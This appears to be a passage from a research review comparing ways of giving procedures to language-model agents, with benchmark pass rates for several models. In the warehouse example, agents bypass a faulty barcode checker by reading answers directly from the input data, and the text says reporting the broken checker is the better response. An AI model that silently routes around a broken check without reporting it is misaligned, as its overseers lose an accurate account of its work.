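For DeepSeek, clearer writing mattered far more than how the procedure was delivered. In a separate comparison, rewriting the original procedures raised its grounded success from 60.6% to 78.4%, while releasing the rewritten text step by step gave 77.8%. This supports the expectation that a clear procedure is enough for a capable model. The researchers had corrected some of the procedures using records from step-by-step pilot runs on the same tasks, which if anything should have favoured step-by-step delivery.

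### Guidance that harms weaker models

*Compile, Then Page* found the opposite pattern. Yu and colleagues compiled customer service procedures from SOPBench into pseudo-code, then tested six models on 125 banking tasks. Each model had the official text, the full pseudo-code, or a runtime system that showed only the current part of the pseudo-code, about 570 characters instead of roughly 10,000. The table gives pass rates:

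| Model | Official text | Full pseudo-code | Current part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

The pseudo-code itself never significantly lowered a score. Showing only the current part helped the two strongest models, a result that held across seven domains, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by 26. GPT-4o mini often kept running checks after it had completed the customer's request.

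A narrow view may have helped Ministral and harmed these two models because the systems move the procedure forward differently. The server in *One Step at a Time* supplies the next instruction, whereas in this system the model has to enter and leave each part of the program itself, and nothing stops it from departing from the program. This explanation is more likely than the amount of text, which can't be the whole reason because Qwen2.5-7B did just as badly when the full pseudo-code remained visible below the current part. It still needs a direct test, since the studies also used different models and tasks. Until then, a scaffold that relies on the model to keep to the procedure can't be assumed to suit every model.

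### When a fixed order costs too much

Step-by-step delivery did worst on procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, grounded success rose by 39.8 points in detecting faked web traffic but fell by 21.6 in classifying videos and by 14.0 in one of two tests on referral fraud. An agent that sees only the current step can't tell that a later one would fit the case better. In a customer service procedure, agents had to check whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved, so they escalated resolved complaints. Swapping the two checks reduced the loss in pilot runs from 14 points to 4.

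A fixed order also makes an agent follow a faulty tool. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure from their main results because its barcode checker disagreed with the correct answers in 62 of 150 cases. Agents that followed every step were right 45% of the time, while agents given the whole text of the procedure reached 57% by reading the answer from the input data. The best response is to report the broken checker, but an agent held to a fixed sequence can do that only if someone has included a step for it.

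Enforcing a rule in code can be worse than giving the model no support when applying the rule takes judgement. Zhang and colleagues also used PM-Bench, where an agent must recognise from ordinary text when to carry out a planned action. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with the conversation alone and 72% with a checklist. Its score was only 55% with a gate that enforced the software's reading of the text. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

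Developers can avoid much of this drawback by compiling only part of a skill. *Compile Away Uncertainty* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns an operation into code only if its inputs and steps are explicit and a program can check the result. The model handles everything else. *SkillSmith* (2026) sorts whole skills in a similar way, converting step-by-step procedures into graphs but keeping style guides and background knowledge as text for the agent to look up. *StateGate* argues that a fixed workflow defeats the purpose of open-ended research, because the agent is supposed to discover the next step itself.
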